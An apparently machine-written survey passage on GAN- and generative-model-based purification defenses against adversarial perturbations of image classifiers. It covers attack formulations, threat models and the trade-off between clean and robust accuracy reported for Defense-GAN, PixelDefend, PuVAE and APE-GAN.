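# Removing adversarial perturbations with GAN-based image transformations, and the accuracy cost of transforming every input

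## Adversarial perturbations, GANs and the data manifold

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "7", "cat" or "school bus". A network that classifies ordinary photographs well can still fail when someone makes a tiny, deliberately chosen change to one, often too slight to see. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013, and researchers have proposed defenses ever since. Some defenses clean the picture before it reaches the classifier, using a second network trained to produce realistic images, often a generative adversarial network (GAN). This network replaces the incoming picture with a similar one, which is meant to remove the perturbation. The replacement may also lose useful detail, causing the classifier to make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

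### What an attack changes

An image can be represented as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel and color channel, each between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an image $x+\delta$ that looks like $x$ but that a classifier labels incorrectly. Visual similarity is hard to define, so researchers usually limit the size of $\delta$ instead, most often measured by the $L_\infty$ or $L_2$ norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number, so a limit of $\epsilon$ lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so limiting it allows a big change in a few places or a small one in many. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception perfectly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the norms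 in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* by arguing that a system that fails against bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why changing each pixel by a few percent can matter. Suppose a score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. The perturbation $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ moves every input in its most damaging direction and shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, which can be in the thousands, even though the limit $\epsilon$ stays fixed. The damage comes far more from the perturbation's direction than from its size, because random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. With 3,072 inputs and weights of similar magnitude, such noise would typically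 move the score about fifty times less.

Attacks differ in how they find that direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes one step that raises the classifier's loss $L$, the measure of error used in training, where $y$ is the true label and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the result back inside the permitted region $x+S$, an operation written $\Pi$:

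$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\right).$$

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output the label the attacker wants. It minimizes $\|\delta\|_p + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs that label, and a search over $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this kind to make a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

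All three attacks use gradients, so a defense can look strong just because it makes gradients hard to compute. FGSM is the weakest of the three. Carlini and colleagues point out that it was not designed as a serious test of robustness and advise against relying on it alone.

### The datasets

Experiments on these defenses keep returning to the same few public image collections, which differ enormously in difficulty.

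| Dataset | Content | Images | Usual format | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 70,000 | 28×28, gray | 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothing, shoes, bags | 70,000 | 28×28, gray | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 60,000 | 32×32, color | 10 |
| CelebA | celebrity faces | about 200,000 | often reduced to 64×64, color | 40 yes/no attributes |
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | about 1.3 million | often 224×224 or 299×299, color | 1,000 |

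Success on MNIST is weak evidence for a defense because the dataset is nearly solved as a classification task and its images are unusually easy to clean. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST with a small network, while a similar network reached 80% on CIFAR-10. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme would erase most changes smaller than 0.5. The customary $L_\infty$ limits reflect this. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10.

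Fashion-MNIST keeps MNIST's format but adds grayscale texture and classes that resemble each other, such as shirts and coats. CelebA suits GANs because faces share a layout. ImageNet is hard for both the classifier and the GAN, since a generator has to cover a thousand kinds of object at a much higher resolution.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker with only query access can submit images and read the labels or confidence scores. The attacker can still estimate the gradient with enough queries, and perturbations computed on a substitute network often work on the target too.

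Another attacker may hold the classifier's weights but not know about the defense in front of it, and so computes $\delta$ against the classifier alone. The most dangerous attacker knows both parts and designs the perturbation to survive the whole pipeline, which makes it an adaptive attack. The term "white-box" is ambiguous for a two-part system because it can mean access to the classifier alone or to everything, so it helps to check which one a given result assumes.

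Some secrecy is legitimate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might hide, from the architecture and weights to the random numbers drawn at test time, but requires that the attacker at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model. Carlini and colleagues go further and want evaluations to assume that the attacker knows everything except small secrets the defender can easily replace. They call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defense "an absolute bare-minimum".

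Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured this difference in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They hardened a CIFAR-10 network and attacked it with seven steps of PGD. When they computed the perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy, much as an attacker unaware of the hardening would, the hardened network still classified 86.0% of images correctly. When they computed them on the hardened network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0%.

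### Two kinds of accuracy, and two kinds of defense

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the whole system, including the defense, labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a specified attack and perturbation size. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible $\delta$, because that $\delta$ usually can't be computed exactly and someone may later find a stronger attack.

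The network that Mądry and colleagues hardened shows why a defense must report both. Their method, adversarial training, is the main alternative to cleaning the input. It solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right],$$

which in practice means attacking each batch of training images with PGD and then updating the weights on the attacked versions. With ordinary training their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

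Robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the hardened network is worth its loss of clean accuracy. Suppose, pessimistically, that the ordinary network gets nothing right under attack, and that every mistake does equal harm. Then the hardened network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about one input in seven is an attack. Few systems are attacked that often. But an error chosen by an attacker may do far more harm than a random one, so Carlini and colleagues make the acceptable loss of clean accuracy depend on the application.

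Those are 2017 figures, and adversarial training has improved since. Robey reports a variant that beat its contemporaries on both clean and robust accuracy, though raising its robustness setting still lowered clean accuracy. Adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. In early MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on FGSM examples cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved clean accuracy. But Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained only on large FGSM perturbations had no resistance to PGD.

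Purification cleans the input and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so an engineer can put a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. A purifier built from a generative model can also be trained without attacked images, so its design does not depend on a particular attack. Adversarial training, by contrast, requires retraining the classifier while running an attack throughout, and it prepares the network for the set $S$ that the designer chose. But purification needs a good model of what unattacked images look like. If that model is poor, the purifier degrades every image it processes, attacked or not.

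### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN supplies such a model. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a short random vector $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. The paper compares them to counterfeiters and police, each side forcing the other to improve. Formally, let $x$ be a random real image, drawn from the distribution $p_{\text{data}}$, and let $z$ be a random latent code. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the following quantity and $G$ to lower it:

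$$V=\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards the discriminator $D$ for scoring real images near 1, and the second rewards it for scoring generated images near 0. Training alternates between updating $D$ for one or more steps and updating the generator $G$ for one step.

For a fixed generator that produces images with density $p_g$, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to prove that the game has a single optimum, where generated images have the same distribution as real ones ($p_g = p_{\text{data}}$) and the best discriminator outputs $1/2$ everywhere.

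The proof assumes that $G$ and $D$ can be any functions. Real generators and discriminators are networks with finitely many weights, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that for these the objective lacks the convexity that would guarantee convergence. A trained generator is therefore not guaranteed to cover its training data. The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which many latent codes produce nearly the same image and whole varieties of the training data never appear. A digit generator might, for example, draw every 1 upright. This is a bigger problem for purification than for image synthesis, because a slanted 1 then has no close counterpart among the generator's outputs, and the purifier will replace it with something else.

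The Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant, replaces the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score. Training limits the score's steepness, so the gap between average scores on real and generated images estimates how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the advantage with two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart. The measure implicit in the original GAN equals $\log 2$ for every nonzero $\theta$, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the segments to bring them together. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which shrinks as the segments approach each other. The paper also reports much less mode collapse.

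In both versions, training yields a map from latent codes to images but not from images to codes, so a purifier needs another way to find the code that fits a given image. Defense-GAN, the best-known system of this type, finds it by search.

### The manifold hypothesis

The parallel lines are a simple example of distributions that occupy a thin surface inside a much larger space, which Arjovsky and colleagues treat as common in real data. An MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, and almost any random choice of those numbers looks like static. Images of digits differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as slant, stroke thickness and the shape of a loop. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images in general lie on or near a surface of this sort, called the data manifold, which has many fewer dimensions than the space around it. A generator's range, the set of all images it can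 produce, is limited in a similar way by construction. If the generator's latent code has 100 entries, its range has at most 100 dimensions, however many pixels each image contains.

GAN-based defenses rely on the idea that an attack works by pushing the image off the manifold. The classifier learned from images near the manifold, so its training did not determine its behavior elsewhere. Moving the image back to the nearest point on the manifold should therefore remove the perturbation and preserve the content.

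In 784 dimensions, on average only about 13% of a random perturbation's squared length lies along any given 100-dimensional flat surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the share drops to about 3%. Moving back to the surface would remove the rest. But attackers do not choose directions at random, and one who knows about the surface can search along it for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The inference also assumes that the generator's range closely matches the data manifold, and mode collapse alone can make that assumption false.

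Attacks may not work by moving images off the manifold. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists this as one explanation among several and describes the cause as an open question. The linear account given above does not depend on a manifold, because many small changes add up to a large change in the classifier's output wherever the image lies. Another explanation is that attacks exploit non-robust features, which are patterns in real images that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. If that account is right, some of what an attacker manipulates belongs to the natural image, and a purifier that removes it also removes evidence the classifier was using.

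The manifold explanation is thus a hypothesis that experiments can test. If it is correct, a clean image should keep its label after purification, and purification should restore an attacked image's original label, even when the attacker knew about the purifier.

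## Projecting an image onto the generator's range

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) applies the manifold idea almost literally. It projects each incoming image onto the range of a trained generator, which means replacing the image with the closest one the generator can produce, and gives the classifier the replacement.

### The search for a latent code

The preparation happens once. The defender trains a Wasserstein GAN on clean images and keeps the generator $G$. The classifier can stay as it is. The defender may also train it on the generator's reconstructions, but on MNIST the two choices gave nearly the same accuracy under attack. Each new image $x$ then goes through four steps:

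1. Draw $R$ random latent codes.
2. From each one, take $L$ steps of gradient descent on $\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$, changing only the code $z$ and leaving the generator's weights fixed.
3. Keep the code $z^*$ whose image ends up closest to $x$.
4. Classify $G(z^*)$. The classifier never receives $x$ itself.

Each descent step compares the generator's current output with $x$ pixel by pixel and passes the difference back through the network to adjust the code. A perfectly trained generator could produce an image arbitrarily close to any real image, so projection would leave clean images almost unchanged.

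The random starts matter because the distance is not a convex function of the code. Suppose $x$ is a 4 and a random code produces a 9. Descent may settle on the 9 that fits best, where every small change to the code makes the fit worse, even though another code would produce a good 4. For a generator with random weights, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* that ordinary descent can stall in a flat region around a negative multiple of the correct code $z_0$. Their algorithm escapes this region by checking at each step whether $-z$ fits better than $z$. Nobody has worked out where descent stalls for a trained generator, so Defense-GAN tries several starts. In one MNIST test under attack, accuracy was 53% with one start and 95% with twenty.

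The search is slow because the usual setting, $L=200$ and $R=10$, needs 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator for every image. Samangouei and colleagues measured 0.68 seconds per 28×28 image on a single GPU. Doubling $L$ doubled the time, but going from one start to ten added only about a quarter, because the starts ran in parallel. Parallel starts add little time only while the GPU has spare capacity. In *Defense-VAE*, Li and Ji (2018) timed the same settings at 442 seconds for 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, or 0.44 seconds each, and found that doubling either $L$ or $R$ doubled the total. Newer hardware would cut these times, but a generator for large color photographs would also need far more computation per pass.

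### A linear example

A linear generator shows what the projection does to noise. Let $G(z)=Az$, where $A$ is an $n\times k$ matrix whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The range is then a flat $k$-dimensional subspace. The search has a single minimum, so one start is enough, and the output is $Px$ with $P=AA^\top$. If the clean image $x$ lies in the range, an attacked image comes out as

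$$P(x+\delta)=x+P\delta.$$

The clean image survives intact, and only the part of the perturbation that lies along the range comes through with it. The squared length of a randomly directed $\delta$ is spread evenly, on average, over $n$ perpendicular directions, and the range contains $k$ of them. So

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P\delta\|^2=\frac{k}{n}\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

In an MNIST image with $n=784$, a change of 0.3 in every pixel has length $0.3\sqrt{784}=8.4$. Projection onto the range of a generator with $k=100$ typically reduces this length to $8.4\sqrt{100/784}\approx 3.0$, equivalent to a change of about 0.11 per pixel. The projection removes 87% of the squared length but only 64% of the length.

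Real images do not lie exactly in the range, and this adds a second source of error:

$$\|P(x+\delta)-x\|^2=\|x-Px\|^2+\|P\delta\|^2.$$

The first term is clean content that the generator cannot reproduce, and the second is noise that it can reproduce. Increasing $k$ reduces the first term and increases the second. Heckel and colleagues saw this trade-off on MNIST when they compared generators with 10-entry and 20-entry codes. The 10-entry generator reproduced noiseless digits less accurately, but when they added noise, its error grew about half as fast as the 20-entry generator's.

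A flat 100-dimensional range would miss between 5% and 10% of the variance in either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that the best-fitting flat subspace needs 86 dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 to capture 95%. For CIFAR-10 the figures are 98 and 216. Even a small loss of variance could affect classification, because variance counts every pixel equally, while a classifier relies on some pixels more than others.

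Trained generators have curved ranges, but theory suggests that the ratio $k/n$ still applies, at least for random noise. Heckel and colleagues proved that their descent method reduces the squared length of Gaussian noise to about $k/n$ of its original value, ignoring factors that depend on the number and size of the layers. Their proof assumes that the generator has random weights and that each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before. Yan, Lai and Liao (2026), in *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, obtained the same ratio for networks trained to remove noise from images that originally lay on a curved surface.

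The proof assumes that the noise is small compared with the surface's reach, the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the surface. Beyond that distance, projection can land on a different part of the surface, which for images of digits might represent a different digit. Surfaces that cross cause a similar problem near the crossing, because the noisy image could have come from either one.

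All these guarantees assume Gaussian noise, but an attacker can choose any noise. Heckel and colleagues point out that an earlier error bound, which covers arbitrary noise, does not guarantee any noise reduction.

### Why adversarial noise is different

An attacker cares more about the classifier's score than about the length of the perturbation. In the linear account from the previous section, a perturbation shifts the score by $w^\top\delta$ before projection and by $w^\top P\delta$ after it. If the range is unrelated to the weights $w$, on average $k/n$ of the shift remains, or 13% in the example. An attacker unaware of the projection would have to make the perturbation nearly eight times larger to restore the original shift.

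An attacker who knows the range can do much better by choosing the most damaging direction inside it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, found that within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one overall. For $d=784$ and $m=100$, that is a factor of 2.8, whereas random noise would have to be about $\sqrt{784}=28$ times as long. They proved the result for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundaries curve only gently, and their experiments on deep networks matched it closely. Projection does not protect against this attack, because it leaves any perturbation inside the range unchanged ($P\delta=\delta$).

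But the generator and the classifier learn from the same images, so the range is not random with respect to $w$, and this may help the defender. Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer networks trained on data that lies exactly in a flat subspace. Each training update is a combination of training images, so it never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to the data. In those directions the weights keep their random starting values, and the network's output remains sensitive to changes there. Under certain conditions on the network's width and the number of perpendicular directions, a small perpendicular perturbation flips the label, and the same perturbation works on many images. Projecting the image onto the subspace would remove it completely.

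*GeoDetect* (2026) provides some evidence of the same tendency in large vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. Attacks on these models tended to shrink the components of these vectors that clean images normally use and enlarge the ones they rarely use. However, this evidence concerns the model's internal vectors, whereas Defense-GAN projects pixels.

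The same projection can therefore remove one attack's perturbation but not another's. Its measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the attacker searched for adversarial images within the generator's range.

### Results under the original attacks

Samangouei and colleagues tested four small classifiers against two kinds of attacker. The first, which could only query the classifier, trained a substitute network on 150 real images plus synthetic ones labeled by querying the classifier, computed FGSM perturbations of size 0.3 on the substitute, and transferred them to the target. The second had direct access to the classifier and the defense, including the random starting codes. It used three attacks: FGSM, FGSM preceded by a small random step, and Carlini-Wagner.

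They compared Defense-GAN with MagNet and with adversarial training on FGSM examples. MagNet, by Meng and Chen, passes the image once through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the classifiers and, for direct attacks, over the three attack methods.

| Test | No defense | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
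|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, transferred FGSM | 50 | 92 | 64 | 72 |
| Fashion-MNIST, transferred FGSM | 35 | 49 | 40 | 58 |
| MNIST, direct attacks | 11 | 97 | 10 | 42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, direct attacks | about 10 | 83 | 11 | 40 |
| CelebA, direct attacks | 7 | 87 | 10 | 33 |

The CelebA task was to classify faces as male or female, so guessing would score about 50%. Without a defense, the attacks reversed nearly every answer, and MagNet barely helped. Defense-GAN remained accurate with only two random starts, though the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to between 75% and 82%, depending on the classifier.

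Defense-GAN was also more consistent than adversarial training. Under transferred attacks on MNIST, its accuracy stayed between 88% and 94% for every pair of classifier and substitute, while adversarial training ranged from 11% to 98%. But on Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training did better on average. Samangouei and colleagues blame the size of the perturbation, since a change of 0.3 can make clothing hard for even a person to recognize. In a separate test on one classifier, Defense-GAN's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 88% at a size of 0.1 to 51% at 0.3, while on MNIST it fell only from 99% to 93%.

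The comparison favors Defense-GAN in one respect, because the adversarially trained networks were trained only on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues had already found such training useless against PGD when the perturbations are large. A network trained on PGD examples would have been a stronger baseline, and the paper includes no PGD attacks.

A bigger problem is that direct access made attacks less damaging against Defense-GAN, although it made attacks on MNIST far more damaging when there was no defense, as one would expect. On Fashion-MNIST, under FGSM of size 0.3, Defense-GAN with the first of the four classifiers achieved 48% to 59% accuracy against transferred perturbations and 88% against direct ones. An attacker with full access can always submit the transferred images, so the true accuracy under full access cannot be higher than the accuracy under transfer. The direct attacks must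 therefore have missed perturbations that would have fooled the classifier.

The likely reason is that an attacker using gradients against the whole system has to differentiate through all $L$ steps of the search. Samangouei and colleagues point out this difficulty themselves and consider it a strength of the design. But the damaging perturbations still exist, and an attacker could find them with another search method.

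An independent test supports the lower figures. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019), in *PuVAE*, tested Defense-GAN against FGSM perturbations of the same size and measured accuracies of 57% to 58% on Fashion-MNIST and 85% to 86% on MNIST. Their classifiers were different and their attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, but their results are much closer to the transferred figures than to the direct ones.

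Photographs were harder still. Li and Ji ran the Defense-GAN code on CIFAR-10 and measured 16% accuracy under transferred FGSM, compared with 12% without the defense. Their perturbation size of 0.3 is about ten times the usual limit for that dataset, so a poor result was likely. But Hwang and colleagues used 0.06 and still measured only about 30% accuracy under FGSM, on classifiers that scored 80% to 82% on clean images.

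The original accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest because stronger attacks soon followed. Wiyatno and colleagues note that researchers circumvented several defenses soon after they were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, where Defense-GAN also appeared.

### PixelDefend: a more probable image nearby

Defense-GAN sets no limit on how far its output may lie from the input, so when the generator's range contains no image close to the input, the output can show a different object. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by searching only a small region around the input.

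Its generative model is a PixelCNN, which differs from a GAN in that it computes an explicit probability for any image. The model predicts each pixel value from the ones that come before it, reading row by row from the top left, and multiplies the results:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}).$$

PixelDefend then looks for the most probable image $x^*$ that differs from the input by at most $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ in any value:

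$$\max_{x^*}\,p(x^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x^*-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

If $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ is at least as large as the attack's perturbation, the original clean image is among the candidates. The search may still return a different image, because the original is often not the most probable image nearby. A very large $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}$ would turn every input into the single most probable image.

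Finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible, and a standard gradient-based optimizer usually ended with a less probable image than it started with. Song and colleagues therefore used a greedy procedure that sets each color value once, in reading order. At each value, the model computes the probability of all 256 possibilities given the pixels already purified, and the procedure picks the most probable one within the permitted distance of the original. For an original value of 120 and $\epsilon_{\text{defend}}=16$, it chooses from 104 to 136. The procedure handled 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one GPU, so it is not much faster than Defense-GAN.

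PixelDefend is based on the observation that attacked images are improbable. Adversarial perturbations of 8/255 typically reduced an image's probability under the PixelCNN by several orders of magnitude. But lower probability alone is evidently not enough to cause an error. Random noise of the same size also made images less probable, yet an ordinary network still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 0% under an iterative attack.

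Song and colleagues tested PixelDefend against several attacks on the classifier and reported the lowest accuracy under any of them. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation size of 8/255, PixelDefend raised this accuracy from 0% to 46% for one network and to 61% for another. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the first network's accuracy from 0% to 83%. They also tried attacking the complete system and invited others to do the same, but in their attempt the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged.

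The benefit of staying close to the input is clearest against the Carlini-Wagner attack. PixelDefend achieved 78% to 79% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, whereas Defense-GAN reached 28% to 38% in tests by Hwang and colleagues. The two experiments used different networks and attack settings, so the gap is only a rough measure of the benefit. Still, Carlini-Wagner perturbations are small, so most of Defense-GAN's errors there probably came from poor reconstructions of the images.

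### Encoders that replace the search

A trained encoder can produce a latent code in a single pass, without a search. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder maps an image to a narrow distribution of latent codes, and the decoder turns a code into an image, as a GAN's generator does. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

PuVAE, the purifier that Hwang and colleagues built this way, also gives both networks a class label. The correct label is unknown at test time, so PuVAE tries all of them. For a digit, it produces ten candidates, one for each label, and passes the one closest to the input to the classifier. Training uses only clean images but adds a penalty whenever a separate classifier fails to recognize the intended label in the output. This penalty has the largest weight in the training objective, 10, compared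 with 0.01 for reconstruction and 0.1 for the distribution of the codes. As a result, candidates look like typical members of their class, even when the input belongs to another one.

This design shifts much of the decision from the classifier to PuVAE. Once PuVAE has selected the candidate it generated as a 7, any reasonable classifier will label it a 7, so the label depends mostly on the pixel distances between the input and ten typical digits. This may work well for MNIST, where members of a class resemble each other, but pixel distance is a poor way to tell a cat from a dog.

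The measured accuracies fit this interpretation. When attacks were computed on the classifier, PuVAE scored 81% to 93% on MNIST, close to Defense-GAN's 85% to 91%. On Fashion-MNIST, PuVAE did better than Defense-GAN under the Carlini-Wagner attack (about 80% versus 68%) but worse under FGSM with a random first step. On CIFAR-10, PuVAE scored only 32% to 36%, and Defense-GAN was no better overall.

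PuVAE's main advantage over Defense-GAN is speed. It purified a batch of 128 MNIST images in 0.11 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds. When Hwang and colleagues limited both to one second, Defense-GAN's accuracy fell to between 69% and 74%. Li and Ji reported a similar advantage for Defense-VAE, an encoder-based purifier that learns from pairs of attacked and clean images. It took 9 seconds per 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, compared with 442 for Defense-GAN.

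The shortcut should remove random noise almost as well as the search does. Heckel and colleagues proved that a single pass through an autoencoder with a $k$-entry code also reduces the squared length of the noise to roughly $k/n$ of its original value, provided that the network does not amplify its inputs too much. This reduction comes from the narrow code, however the encoder computes it. But an encoder's gradients are easy to compute, so an attacker can target it directly. Samangouei and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer the search over MagNet's encoder, although their own direct-attack results show how misleading an obstacle to computing gradients can be.

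### What a small remainder can do

All these purifiers leave some of the perturbation behind, and even a small remainder can fool a classifier. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. Unlike a real purifier, they had both the clean image and the exact perturbation, so they could remove part of the perturbation without altering the rest of the image. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs and a network that classified 79% of them correctly when clean.

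FGSM perturbations of size 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy to 11%. Deleting a randomly chosen half of each perturbation made almost no difference, and deleting 80% raised accuracy only to 17%.

Their figures for the undefended network suggest that the full attack was many times stronger than it needed to be, so removing most of the perturbation still left enough to fool the network. A complete FGSM perturbation of just 1/255 had already reduced accuracy to 16%. By the linear account, a fifth of a perturbation of size 8/255 should shift the score about as much as a complete one of size 1.6/255, which is larger than that.

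An attack can also be redundant, so that removing part of the perturbation doesn't stop it. Niu and colleagues split PGD perturbations of size 8/255 into one band of coarse structure and three bands of fine detail. Deleting the coarse band alone gave 2% accuracy, and deleting any single fine band gave 0%. Accuracy recovered to 70% only when they deleted the coarse band and two of the fine ones. A filter that removes only fine detail, as many simple purifiers do, would leave a working attack. Similarly, they found that deleting three-quarters of the change PGD caused in an autoencoder's latent code restored accuracy only to about 48%.

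Projection, unlike random deletion, might remove precisely the directions that do the most harm, but the experiment still shows that the percentage removed is a poor measure of a purifier. The remainder has to be small enough for the classifier to tolerate, and a defender can also raise that tolerance. Song and colleagues did this by putting PixelDefend in front of a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples. At a perturbation size of 8/255, under the strongest attack, the FGSM-trained network scored 0% alone and 69% with PixelDefend, while an ordinary network with PixelDefend scored 46%. Song and colleagues suspect that purified images are still imperfect and that the adversarially trained network handles the remaining imperfections better.

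## Networks trained to map attacked images to clean ones

An encoder is faster than Defense-GAN's search, but it still compresses the image into a short latent code, which loses detail. Another GAN design avoids the code by using a generator that takes a whole image as input and outputs a cleaned image of the same size in a single forward pass. To train the generator, the defender attacks a set of clean images, pairs each attacked image $x'=x+\delta$ with its original $x$, and adjusts the generator until its output for $x'$ is close to $x$.

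Most experiments with this design assume the attacker knows the classifier but not the purifier, so the robust accuracies they report may be much too high.

### The combined loss

A typical training loss for the generator has up to four terms:

$$L_G=\lambda_1\|G(x')-x\|_2^2-\lambda_2\log D(G(x'))+\lambda_3\|f_l(G(x'))-f_l(x)\|_1+\lambda_4\,\mathrm{CE}(f(G(x')),y).$$

The discriminator $D$ learns to tell purified images from clean ones, and $f_l$ is the output of the $l$-th layer of a classifier $f$. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when $f$ gives the true label $y$ a high probability. Most systems use only two or three of the terms.

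The pixel term preserves the content of each image by penalizing anything that moves or changes color. Used alone, it produces blurry images, because the output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x'$. If a thin stripe might lie one pixel to the left or right, the average is a gray smear. *RemedyGS* (2025) reports this problem in a defense for software that builds 3D scenes from photographs, and describes adding a discriminator to fix it.

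The discriminator term preserves sharpness and texture because blurred images are easy to detect. But a discriminator given only the output image would classify a sharp picture of the wrong animal as real, so the pixel term is still needed.

Neither term does much to remove a small perturbation. If the generator returns an image attacked at 8/255 unchanged, its mean squared error is at most $(8/255)^2\approx 0.001$, and a slight blur could easily produce a larger error. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) points out that a tiny difference between two images grows as it passes through the classifier's layers, which fits what Niu and colleagues found about small remainders. The paper therefore replaces the pixel term with the feature term, the difference between the classifier's internal responses to the two images. *Adversarial Attacks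 and Defences Competition* (2018) lists two choices of layer, the topmost convolutional layer and the raw class scores. It also describes a version that uses the fourth term, which trains the purifier on the true labels, with the classifier's weights fixed, to produce images that are classified correctly regardless of how they look.

### APE-GAN

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) proposed the original GAN version in *APE-GAN*. Their loss used only the pixel and discriminator terms, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their generator shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. All the attacked images in their training pairs were made with FGSM, with perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet.

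APE-GAN was also tested on attacks that were not used to train it. DeepFool looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. JSMA and the $L_0$ version of Carlini-Wagner change only a few pixels but may change them a lot. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with APE-GAN.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 → 98.8 | 90.1 → 89.7 | 77.1 → 76.0 |
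| FGSM | 3.7 → 97.2 | 22.2 → 73.6 | 27.1 → 59.9 |
| DeepFool | 2.9 → 97.8 | 1.7 → 80.8 | 1.6 → 54.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0 → 98.5 | 0 → 69.5 | 0.3 → 73.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 0 → 73.0 | 0 → 53.1 | 0 → 70.6 |
| JSMA | 2.2 → 61.4 | 5.9 → 61.7 | 1.3 → 55.0 |

The classifiers differ from attack to attack, so small differences within a column mean little. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier in the Carlini-Wagner tests classified only 79.8% of clean images correctly.

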